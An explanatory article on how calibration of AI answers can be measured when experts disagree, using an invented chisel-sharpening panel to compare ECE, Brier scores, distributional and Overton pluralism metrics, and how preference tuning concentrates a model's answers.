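# How well AI answers are calibrated on questions with no single correct answer

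## What calibration means and why some questions have no single answer

Calibration is the agreement between how confident an answer is and how often such answers turn out right. A forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days is calibrated, at that level, if rain falls on about eighty of them. Researchers apply the same test to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary prose and will attach a percentage to an answer on request. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

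P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence that goes with the answer. In words: of all answers at 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and the same goes for 60% or 95%. The condition concerns a batch of answers, so a single wrong answer at 80% proves nothing. Nor does calibration require much knowledge. A system that is right half the time and always reports 50% meets the condition perfectly.

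Language models are mostly poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on reading tests, science quizzes, logic puzzles and other question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were most overconfident on hard material, while on the easy sets most models were more accurate than they claimed. Newer models vary in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plainer version of the same test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on four-choice questions,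 and five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time.

The largest gap between stated confidence and results comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it gave itself a 61.7% chance of resolving a problem, but it resolved only about one in ten. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, but the researchers could still score its attempts because a proof can be checked for validity.

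### What fails without an answer key

Each of those figures depends on someone being able to mark an answer right or wrong. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a tutorial on the usual measures, identifies this as an assumption they share. Many questions people ask language models do not meet it because they are contested, meaning that competent experts answer them differently.

In an invented example, someone asks twenty experienced woodworkers at what angle to sharpen a bench chisel, the general-purpose chisel of a workshop. Ten say 25 degrees, six say 30 and four say 35. All three angles occur in real advice, and choosing between them involves a trade-off. George Vondriska explains in a video for WWGOA, a woodworking site, that a 25-degree edge is pointier and dulls a little faster, while a 30-degree edge is more robust.

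Suppose a language model answers "25 degrees" and reports 80% confidence. To find out whether it is overconfident, one would collect many such answers and count how many were right, but someone must first decide what "right" means here. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. It is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By these definitions, the chisel question has three fairly reasonable answers and no correct one.

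If the panel's modal (most common) answer is treated as the correct one, the standard measure of calibration can penalise a system for representing disagreement accurately. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with short texts, each labelled by a hundred people, often with divided results. The paper considers an ideal system that reproduces the human split exactly, so if 60 people chose a label, the system assigns it 60%. This system always picks the majority label, so it is always right by the majority's standard, but its confidence stays well below 100%. The standard measure therefore rates it as badly miscalibrated, with an error of 0.25 (zero is perfect), compared with 0.14 for an ordinary trained model.

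The reverse failure matters more in practice. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a system adjusted to match majority labels can look well calibrated but be far too confident compared with the actual spread of human answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error on an individual case does not shrink, and generally grows, as people disagree more.

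A vote share describes the panel, so 50% of the votes for 25 degrees doesn't by itself mean that 25 degrees has a 50% chance of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a vote share can be read as a probability of being correct only if, among all questions with the same split, an option with 60% of the votes is correct 60% of the time. Checking that requires an answer key, which these questions don't have.

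Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin flip will match one of them. They looked at chest X-rays for which five radiologists had supplied the reference answers and three other radiologists had read the same images. The three matched the majority of the five about 95% of the time when the five were nearly unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two, not far above the 50% expected from a coin flip. Some of the split X-rays may also be harder to read, so the three may have made more real mistakes on them, and the score can't separate those mistakes from the effect of disagreement in the reference answers. Direct measurements of craft advice are scarce,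 so applying this to woodworkers is an analogy, though the arithmetic of a split panel is the same.

### Where the spread comes from

Whether the woodworkers' disagreement is a problem depends on why they disagree. The closest research concerns annotators, the people who label data for training and testing AI systems. Its classifications of the causes differ in detail. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotator. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) attributes it to unclear tasks, inputs that lack context, and the annotator's own attitude and experience. For advice, it is convenient to divide the causes into four.

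**Missing circumstances.** The question leaves out something that the answer depends on, such as the asker's skill, tools or purpose. Popular Woodworking's *Chisel Sharpening Angles* (1999) tells a reader who had found 30 degrees in a book and 25 on his new chisels that the angle depends on the job: 25 degrees for paring (slicing off thin shavings), 30 for general bench work, and 35 for a mortising chisel, which is struck with a mallet. A contributor to a Fine Woodworking forum says he uses 30 degrees because of the hard wood he works in and the steel of his tools. The word "angle" is also ambiguous, because many woodworkers grind a chisel at one angle and then hone a narrow strip at the tip more steeply. A chisel with a 25-degree main bevel and a 35-degree tip could be described by either number, so some of the ten who said 25 and the four who said 35 may own identical chisels.

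**Unsettled evidence.** Woodworkers report conflicting evidence on whether a steeper edge lasts longer. Christopher Schwarz, writing for Popular Woodworking, says that a 35-degree tool goes a little longer between sharpenings than a 25-degree one. A reader replies with Normand Leblanc's test of plane irons, in which 28 degrees did best and performance dropped at angles much beyond 30. Another reader reports that edges in A2, a common tool steel, crumble at 30 degrees or lower and hold at 35. Results for plane irons may not apply to chisels, and workshop impressions are weaker evidence than trials, so a careful woodworker could conclude either that a steeper edge lasts longer or that it doesn't. Better tests would reduce this part of the disagreement.

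Some disagreement comes from **taste and values**, and no test would reduce it. Schwarz once kept his chisels at three different angles but stopped because he found keeping track of them annoying. He now sharpens every chisel and plane iron at 35 degrees, and concedes that many woodworkers will call this wrong-headed. He knows the case for matching the angle to the job but gives more weight to simplicity. A post on the blog of Lost Art Press, a woodworking publisher, makes a similar argument for using one angle or a few, while acknowledging that most sharpening experts recommend many.

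**Error and inconsistency.** Experts sometimes misremember, misread the question, or answer differently when tired. One of Schwarz's readers set up his grinder about forty years ago and admits that he couldn't name the angle from memory. If a survey required a number, he would have to guess, and his guess would be counted as an expert's answer.

Only the last of these is noise in the ordinary sense. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) also separates true errors from valid variation, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering annotators to address error and rewriting the instructions to address subjectivity. But a tally of 10, 6 and 4 looks the same whichever mixture of sources produced it. One way to distinguish the sources is to question the annotators again. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled pairs of sentences,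 explained each label, and in a second round judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. For one pair, a single label conflicted with four others, and neither the annotator who gave it nor the colleagues upheld it on review, so it counted as an error. Minority labels that survive the review count as legitimate. A panel of woodworkers could do this too, but most surveys of experts record one answer per person and don't include a review.

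A different kind of uncertainty arises when a model lacks a fact. For example, the angle at which a certain factory grinds a certain chisel has one right answer, which the manufacturer knows and no expert disputes, but a model may not have it. ConfidenceBench includes questions of this kind, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Looking up the fact removes this uncertainty entirely, whereas looking up the woodworkers' votes would still leave the model, like a well-read human, with three defensible angles.

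Michael and colleagues built a test that clearly separates the two kinds of uncertainty, though it deals with chance rather than disagreement. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. Official US life tables supply the true probabilities. Because of chance, even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering came close to that limit, scoring 54.2% with a mean confidence of 53.5%. Plain chat models scored almost as well, at 52.8%, but their mean confidence was 66.5%. Contested questions have no equivalent of a life table, so we can't calculate how uncertain a model should be about them.

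### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This is called sampling. Suppose that, after the words "sharpen it at", the model assigns 50% to "25", 30% to "30" and 20% to "35" (these figures are again invented). Then about half of all runs will recommend 25 degrees. Since each token depends on those before it, a run that has drawn "35" will usually go on to give reasons for 35, and the reader will see a confident paragraph with no sign that the number was drawn at random.

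The variety in a model's answers depends partly on a setting called temperature, which has nothing to do with woodwork. In the notation of *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), the model first produces a raw score z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay at 50, 30 and 20%. At τ = 0.5 the leading answer rises to about 66%, and 35 degrees falls to about 10%. At τ = 2 the three move closer together, to 42, 32 and 26%. As τ approaches zero, the model gives the leading answer practically every time.

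The scores come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes one openly documented collection of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of which came from a general crawl of the web. Patterns that are common in the text become common in the output. A pretrained model therefore partly reflects how often people *write* "25 degrees", which may not match how many good woodworkers would recommend it, because beginners' guides copy one another and many experts never publish.

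After pretraining, models go through preference tuning. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. This helps turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions usefully, but it also changes the probabilities learned in pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretrained models are often calibrated and that later training may make them less so. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that this later training leaves models' answers less varied than the population's.

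### Three things an asker may want

What would a good answer to the chisel question be? That depends on the person asking, who may want any of three things.

Someone at the grinder may want a single recommendation, and either 25 or 30 degrees will do. A list of schools of thought would only slow them down.

Someone writing an article, or deciding how far to trust a teacher, may want to know how expert opinion is divided. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two properties relevant to this. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a reference population does, so across twenty conversations it would recommend 25 degrees about ten times, 30 about six times and 35 about four times. Each asker would see only one number and learn nothing about the split. An *Overton-pluralistic* model (named after the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable)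 gives all the reasonable answers in one response. A bare list doesn't distinguish fringe views from common ones, however, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding how much support each answer has.

The third asker wants help choosing for their own case. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *steerable* if it can faithfully answer from a given perspective. They mainly have values and social groups in mind, but a circumstance such as "I chop mortises in oak and own no grinder" can also define the perspective. A useful reply either explains the circumstances in which each option is better or asks what the chisel is for. If woodworkers disagree because the question leaves out circumstances, such a reply can resolve most of the disagreement. If they disagree because their tastes differ, the model can only describe each choice's advantages and drawbacks, and the asker has to decide how much they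 mind sharpening.

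## How to score an answer when experts disagree

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, so that all the answers between, say, 80% and 90% go together. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

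ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that were right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gap is 15 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

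ECE looks only at the option the model prefers. The Brier score takes in every option. For a single question it is

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the option that turned out right and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that puts everything on a wrong option scores 2. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, points out that the formula still works if y is itself a probability, such as the fraction of annotators who chose a label. The best forecast is then that fraction.

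To compute either measure, someone has to decide which answer was right. On a contested question, there are at least two reasonable ways to decide, and they can lead to opposite rankings of the same forecasts.

### One panel, two rankings

Of the twenty invented woodworkers, ten chose 25 degrees, six chose 30 and four chose 35. Suppose forecast A gives these angles probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, while forecast B gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as their shares of the vote.

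If the modal answer counts as correct, A scores 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015, and B scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Lower is better, so A wins easily.

Now suppose we draw one of the twenty woodworkers at random and count that person's answer as correct. Half the time the answer is 25 degrees and the scores are the same as before. But when the woodworker says 30 or 35, A scores 1.715, while B scores 0.78 for 30 and 0.98 for 35. On average A scores 0.865 and B scores 0.62, so B wins. This standard is less odd than it sounds, because it is what a researcher applies, knowingly or not, whenever a dataset holds one expert's answer per question. (Some tests of clinical judgement use a relative of it, giving partial credit for answers that only part of the panel chose.)

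ECE reverses in the same way. The table imagines a large batch of questions that all split like the chisel votes.

| Measure (lower is better) | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, modal answer correct | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| Brier score, randomly drawn expert correct | 0.865 | 0.62 |
| ECE, modal answer correct | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| ECE, randomly drawn expert correct | 0.40 | 0 |

Both measures work, but they evaluate probabilities of different things. Forecast A predicts well which angle will top the poll but predicts poorly what the next woodworker will say.

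The average Brier score against a random expert also splits neatly into two parts. If q stands for the panel's shares, it equals

(1 − Σ qₖ²) + Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The left-hand part, 0.62 for the chisel votes, comes from the disagreement itself, and no forecast can get below it. B scores exactly 0.62, while A scores 0.245 higher because its forecast differs from the votes. This makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across questions. A score of 0.62 is the best possible here but would be very poor on a question where every expert agrees.

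The modal standard also gives experts low scores when they disagree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues show that if each expert sides with the majority with probability p, an expert's expected accuracy against the majority answer is p. At 60% agreement, an expert who answers 100 questions has about a 98% chance of matching the majority on at least 50, but less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching it on at least 80. At 90% agreement, the chance of matching it on at least 80 is 99%. A competent woodworker would therefore score 50% on questions like the chisel one, where picking one of the three angles at random would score 33%.

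Researchers who compared radiologists with AI models on X-rays recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. When their reference panel was close to unanimous, radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 20 points at spotting medical support devices. When the panel split three to two, the models did slightly better than the radiologists. A single pooled score would have hidden how far behind the models were on the cases with the clearest answers.

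Leznik uses a medical example to separate two questions that a score can confuse. A radiologist looks at a scan and says she is 70% confident that it shows a malignancy, and a biopsy later determines whether it does. One question is whether 70% was the right degree of belief given the scan, and the other is what the biopsy found. To score the belief, Leznik proposes a variant of ECE that replaces the share of right answers in each bin with the average of the probability labels. In a simulation with known probabilities, a model that reports them exactly gets an error of zero. But if the researcher first rounds each known probability to yes or no, ordinary ECE gives the same model an error of 0.115, whether there are 500 cases or 10,000.

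Leznik overstates the case by claiming that ECE favours overconfident models even when the labels are real biopsy results. If many scans each have a 51% chance of being malignant, about 51% of them will turn out malignant, so the ECE of a model that says 51% shrinks towards zero as scans accumulate. Leznik concedes this elsewhere in the paper. ECE favours overconfident models when a divided judgement is rounded to a single label, as happens in a majority vote. In the chisel poll, there is also no later result, like a biopsy, to correct that label.

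### Comparing an answer with the whole panel

The alternative is to keep all the votes. Baan and colleagues, whose perfect vote-matching system came out as badly miscalibrated, argue that calibration on divided questions should hold for each question separately. The probability a model gives to each option should equal the share of people who choose it:

P(Y = c | X = x) = f_c(x), for every option c,

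where x is the question and f_c(x) is the model's probability for option c.

Estimating the left-hand side takes many votes on the same question, so they used ChaosNLI, a collection of 4,645 short text problems with 100 human votes each. Its makers picked problems on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. One problem says that a woman is crafting a design on a loom and asks whether the statement "she is sewing" is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The votes were 35, 34 and 31.

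Baan and colleagues propose three measures, each of which catches something different. One compares entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and for three options it reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when they are equally likely. The chisel votes have an entropy of 1.49 bits and forecast A has 0.57, so A's probabilities are far too concentrated. Entropy doesn't depend on which option gets which probability, so a forecast of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has the same entropy as the votes even though it makes 35 degrees the favourite. Another measure therefore checks whether the model ranks the options in the same order as the panel, but it doesn't detect exaggeration, since a forecast of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) has the order right.

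The strictest measure is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is ½ (0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.4 for forecast A and zero for forecast B, which matches the votes. Many papers instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it is about 0.15 between A and the votes. Some papers report its square root, which is larger, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used.

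A model can have a low ECE and still match people's votes poorly. Baan and colleagues took RoBERTa, an older language model trained to label such texts, and applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished model's temperature until its confidence fits its accuracy. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which is nearly perfect by that measure, but the average total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling removed some of the worst mismatches, but it also reduced the number of texts on which the model matched people almost exactly. To see what was achievable, they built stand-in classifiers from 20 of the 100 votes per text, and these came much closer to the full panel than RoBERTa did before or after scaling.

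If woodworkers as a whole split exactly 50, 30 and 20%, the votes of a twenty-person panel would still differ from that split by about 0.12 on average, by chance alone. A distance of 0.1 between a model and such a panel may therefore be the closest match anyone can demonstrate. Baan and colleagues add that their measures can't distinguish real disagreement from careless votes, and that a single set of votes may combine groups with quite different views.

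A single distance also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. Forecasts of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) are both 0.2 from the chisel votes. The first gives no chance to an angle that a fifth of the panel recommends, while the second includes all three angles but ranks the wrong one first. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting separately whether a model has dropped any credible minority answer.

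### Three targets and their tests

All these measures assume that a model should reproduce the panel's shares. Of the three targets that Sorensen and colleagues define, only distributional pluralism demands this. If P_M is the model's distribution over answers and P_G that of a group G, the condition is

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x), for every answer y to question x.

The test measures the distance, such as total variation, between how often the model gives each answer and how often people in a chosen group do. Sorensen and colleagues think this approach is mainly useful when a model stands in for a population, for example to try out a survey before paying for the real one. They also note its weaknesses: someone has to choose the group, many open questions have no record of how often people give each answer, and a model that copies frequencies will also copy harmful answers that are common.

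Under Overton pluralism, a response should include every reasonable answer to a question, and it is scored by how many it includes. But a bare list can create false balance by making the answers seem equally well supported. Someone must also decide which answers are reasonable, and asking experts to do that for every question is slow.

A steerable model must follow a stated perspective or circumstance faithfully, and it is easy to mistake mere movement for success. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how much closer the model gets to the people concerned:

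Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

P₀ is the model's distribution before the prompt states the circumstance, P_s is its distribution afterwards, P_H is that of the relevant experts, and D is a distance. If experts who chop mortises split 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 over the three angles, and the model starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance between them is 0.4. If adding "mortising" to the prompt moves the model to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the distance falls to 0.1, so Δ, the reduction in distance, is +0.3. If the model instead switches to recommending 35 degrees every time, it has responded to the circumstance, but the distance rises to 0.6 and Δ is −0.2. Sorensen and colleagues warn of a similar problem with social groups, where a label can call up a stereotype.

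An answer can meet one target and miss another. A model that matches the panel's shares across many conversations may still include only one angle in each response, while a model that always lists all three covers every angle but doesn't match the shares. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that model-written reviews could cover the topics people raise without matching how often people raise them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that preference tuning and similar methods may trade matching the shares for covering more angles, because tuned models pack into one long response what the untuned model spreads over several. Such a model looks less varied across separate samples but may look better when judged on the one response a reader gets.

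### Counting the reasonable answers

The most developed test of coverage is OvertonBench, from Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. For one response, coverage is

coverage = (number of viewpoints the response represents) / (number of viewpoints people hold)

The overall score is the average coverage across all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of people who hold it. On whether government should tighten gun control or protect gun rights, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that represents only the case for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) has coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but weighted coverage of 0.66. On the chisel question, the answer "use 25 or 30 degrees" would have coverage of 0.67 and weighted coverage of 0.8.

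To find out which viewpoints exist, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender, ethnicity and party. They used 60 questions, 15 on contested political issues and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant took three questions, wrote a short opinion on each, and voted on at least ten opinions written by others. An algorithm then grouped people who agreed and disagreed with the same opinions. Participants also read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each represented their own perspective. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people in that group gave it an average of at least 4. This test is stricter than searching the text for a mention of a view, because the people who hold the view judge how well the answer represents it.

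The eight models scored 0.39 on average, with individual scores from about 0.35 to 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so the models covered slightly more than two on average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any model covered it raised the score only to 0.687.

The models' weighted scores averaged 0.48, below the 0.524 that a response would earn by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 beat 0.524. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that large groups may give noisier ratings, because people who share a viewpoint do not all agree on whether a response represents it. If so, the measuring method explains part of the shortfall. Rankings also varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the rest.

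These eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. A more important limitation for expert advice is that the participants were members of the public, and the researchers chose questions that need no specialist knowledge. The same method would work with a panel of woodworkers or doctors, but the figure of 0.39 wouldn't apply to them.

Coverage has a flaw that any student who has padded an exam answer will recognise. A response that tells the reader to sharpen at 10, 25, 30, 35, 45 or 60 degrees covers all three of the panel's angles and scores 1.0. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that researchers must pair coverage with validity, the share of the response's viewpoints that people actually support:

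validity = (viewpoints in the response that people support) / (all viewpoints in the response)

The list of six angles has a validity of 0.5. The proposed scoring method also removes duplicates, so that "30 degrees" and "slightly steeper than 25, about 30" count as one view.

Validity depends on how well the panel represents the experts. If one woodworker in twenty prefers 20 degrees for fine paring, a random panel of twenty will include nobody with that view more than a third of the time. A model that mentions 20 degrees would then lose marks for a view that some experts hold. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, address this by scoring people on the same scale. They set aside a second human sample, as large as the model's, and measured how much of the first human sample each covered. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, five open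 models running at a low temperature covered 21% of the human answers, and 97% of the models' answers fell within the human range. At a higher temperature, they covered 50%, with 92% within range. The second human sample covered 89%, with 90% within range. A perfect validity score is therefore not a sensible goal, because about a tenth of people's answers fall outside the range of an earlier group.

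Even with validity added, the two numbers don't account for an answer's length. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonBench score always improves when a response includes more perspectives, although adding one group's view may lower another group's approval and a longer answer is harder to read. This matters now because researchers have begun to train models for coverage and grade them on these same 60 questions, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

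### What a clarifying question can remove

Some of the spread in experts' answers, which we have so far treated as fixed, exists only because the question left something out. We can use entropy to measure how much of the spread comes from this.

Suppose that half of all chisel questions come from people who chop mortises and half from people who pare. Experts split 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 over the three angles for mortising, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for paring. Averaging the two gives the original votes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which have a spread of 1.49 bits. Once the use is known, the spread is 1.36 bits for mortising and 0.47 for paring, or 0.92 on average. Asking whether the person is mortising or paring therefore removes an average of 0.57 bits, a little under two-fifths of the disagreement.

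If the model doesn't ask whether the user is mortising or paring, its best single answer is 25 degrees. Half the experts would agree with that overall, but only one in ten would for mortising. If it asks, it can recommend 30 degrees for mortising (half agree) and 25 for paring (nine in ten agree), which raises average agreement from 50% to 70%. An answer that gives the angle for each use achieves the same without the extra exchange, provided the reader knows which case applies.

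Expert agreement with the advice rises only for people who chop mortises, from 10% to 50%. People who pare get the same advice, 25 degrees, whether or not the model asks, though asking lets the model recommend it with more confidence. Experts still disagree about mortising after the question, and asking about the steel or the wood might narrow the spread of their answers further. A clarifying question is useful if its answer would change the advice, and a model can estimate this in advance by comparing the spread of expert answers before and after the question.

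Forecast A's 90% on 25 degrees was far too confident for the general question, but it is almost exactly right for paring, only 0.05 from the experts. A model's answer that seems overconfident may rest on an unstated assumption about the intended use, and would be fine with that assumption stated.

Pooling can also hide serious mistakes. A model could swap the two uses, giving the paring split for mortising and the mortising split for paring. Its answers would still average 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over all questions, so its distance from the pooled votes would be zero, although its distance for each use taken separately would be 0.8. Wu and Bodhwani prove the general point with a similar invented case. The point applies whenever a panel's total mixes groups or circumstances, so a good match to the pooled votes is weak evidence that the model gives any particular person the right advice.

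### Is expert opinion the right thing to match?

The main objection to these measures is that they reward agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong together. Their votes aren't independent evidence. If eighteen of the twenty woodworkers had learned 25 degrees from the same manual, a model that put 90% on 25 would match the panel perfectly, but the match would mostly reflect what the manual recommended.

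The objection is strongest when the question has a factual answer that is not yet known, such as which angle keeps an edge longest in a given steel and wood. Suppose the experts split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on that question, and a model's forecast, based on the existing trials, is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Its distance from the votes is 0.4, the same as forecast A's. If a careful experiment then shows that 30 degrees lasts longest, the model's Brier score is 0.14, while the forecast that copied the votes scores 0.78 and forecast A scores 1.715. Before the experiment, distance from the panel could not distinguish the model's well-informed forecast from forecast A, which was merely overconfident. On factual questions, then, researchers should replace the panel as soon as a better standard exists. Until then, a large distance is a reason to look at the model's evidence, but does not prove anything by itself.

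The objection does not apply in some cases. If someone asks how woodworkers are divided over chisel angles, the correct answer is the division itself, and a model that reports 90% for 25 degrees is wrong. The same is true when a researcher uses a model to stand in for a population. When experts differ only in taste, there is no further truth for them to get wrong, but an asker with different tastes still has no reason to follow the majority.

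Matching the spread of expert votes makes sense for the percentages a model reports, but much less for a single recommendation. If the model draws its advice at random in proportion to the votes, a randomly chosen expert will agree with it 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If it always says 25 degrees, that rises to 50%. Wu and Bodhwani make a related distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more room than their share of the votes, and it would be unfair to mark it down for a mismatch its designers intended.

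Matching the split of opinion in a panel does not make a model neutral, because someone has to choose the panel. Twenty furniture makers, twenty timber framers and twenty weekend hobbyists could each split differently over the same chisel, and a model that matched one group perfectly could differ widely from the other two. The score means little unless the researcher says whose opinions it uses and why they should matter to the person asking the question.

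## How training narrows the range of answers

In pretraining, a language model pays a penalty at every token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. Suppose that half of all texts about chisel angles continue with "25", 30% with "30" and 20% with "35". Over many such texts, the average penalty is

−Σ qₖ log₂ pₖ

where q stands for the shares in the text and p for the model's probabilities. A model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 pays 1.49 bits on average, while a model with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 pays 2.24. No set of probabilities does better than the shares themselves, so pretraining pushes a model towards the spread of answers in its training text.

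Preference tuning has a different goal. From raters' choices between pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score, or reward. In the usual version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r is the reward. An advantage of 1 means that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to earn more reward. If nothing but average reward counted, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, however slim its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single answer to this objective.

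### The formula for a tuned model

To keep the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ stands for the model's probabilities before tuning and π for those afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The reward dominates when β is low, and raising β keeps the model closer to its original probabilities.

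The probabilities that maximise this expression follow a simple rule:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

In words, multiply each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero yields

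r(y) − β (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, which is the rule above. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and that research on tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

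Suppose a pretrained model gives the three chisel angles probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first angle, 25 degrees, has a reward of 1, and the others have 0. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.39, for 25 degrees and 1 for the others. The products are 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The table shows how these probabilities change with β.

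| | 25 degrees | 30 degrees | 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

We can check that the rule finds the best compromise at β = 0.5. A model that always says 25 degrees gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a score of 0.65. The unchanged model gets a reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5. The model with probabilities 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05 scores 0.72, more than either.

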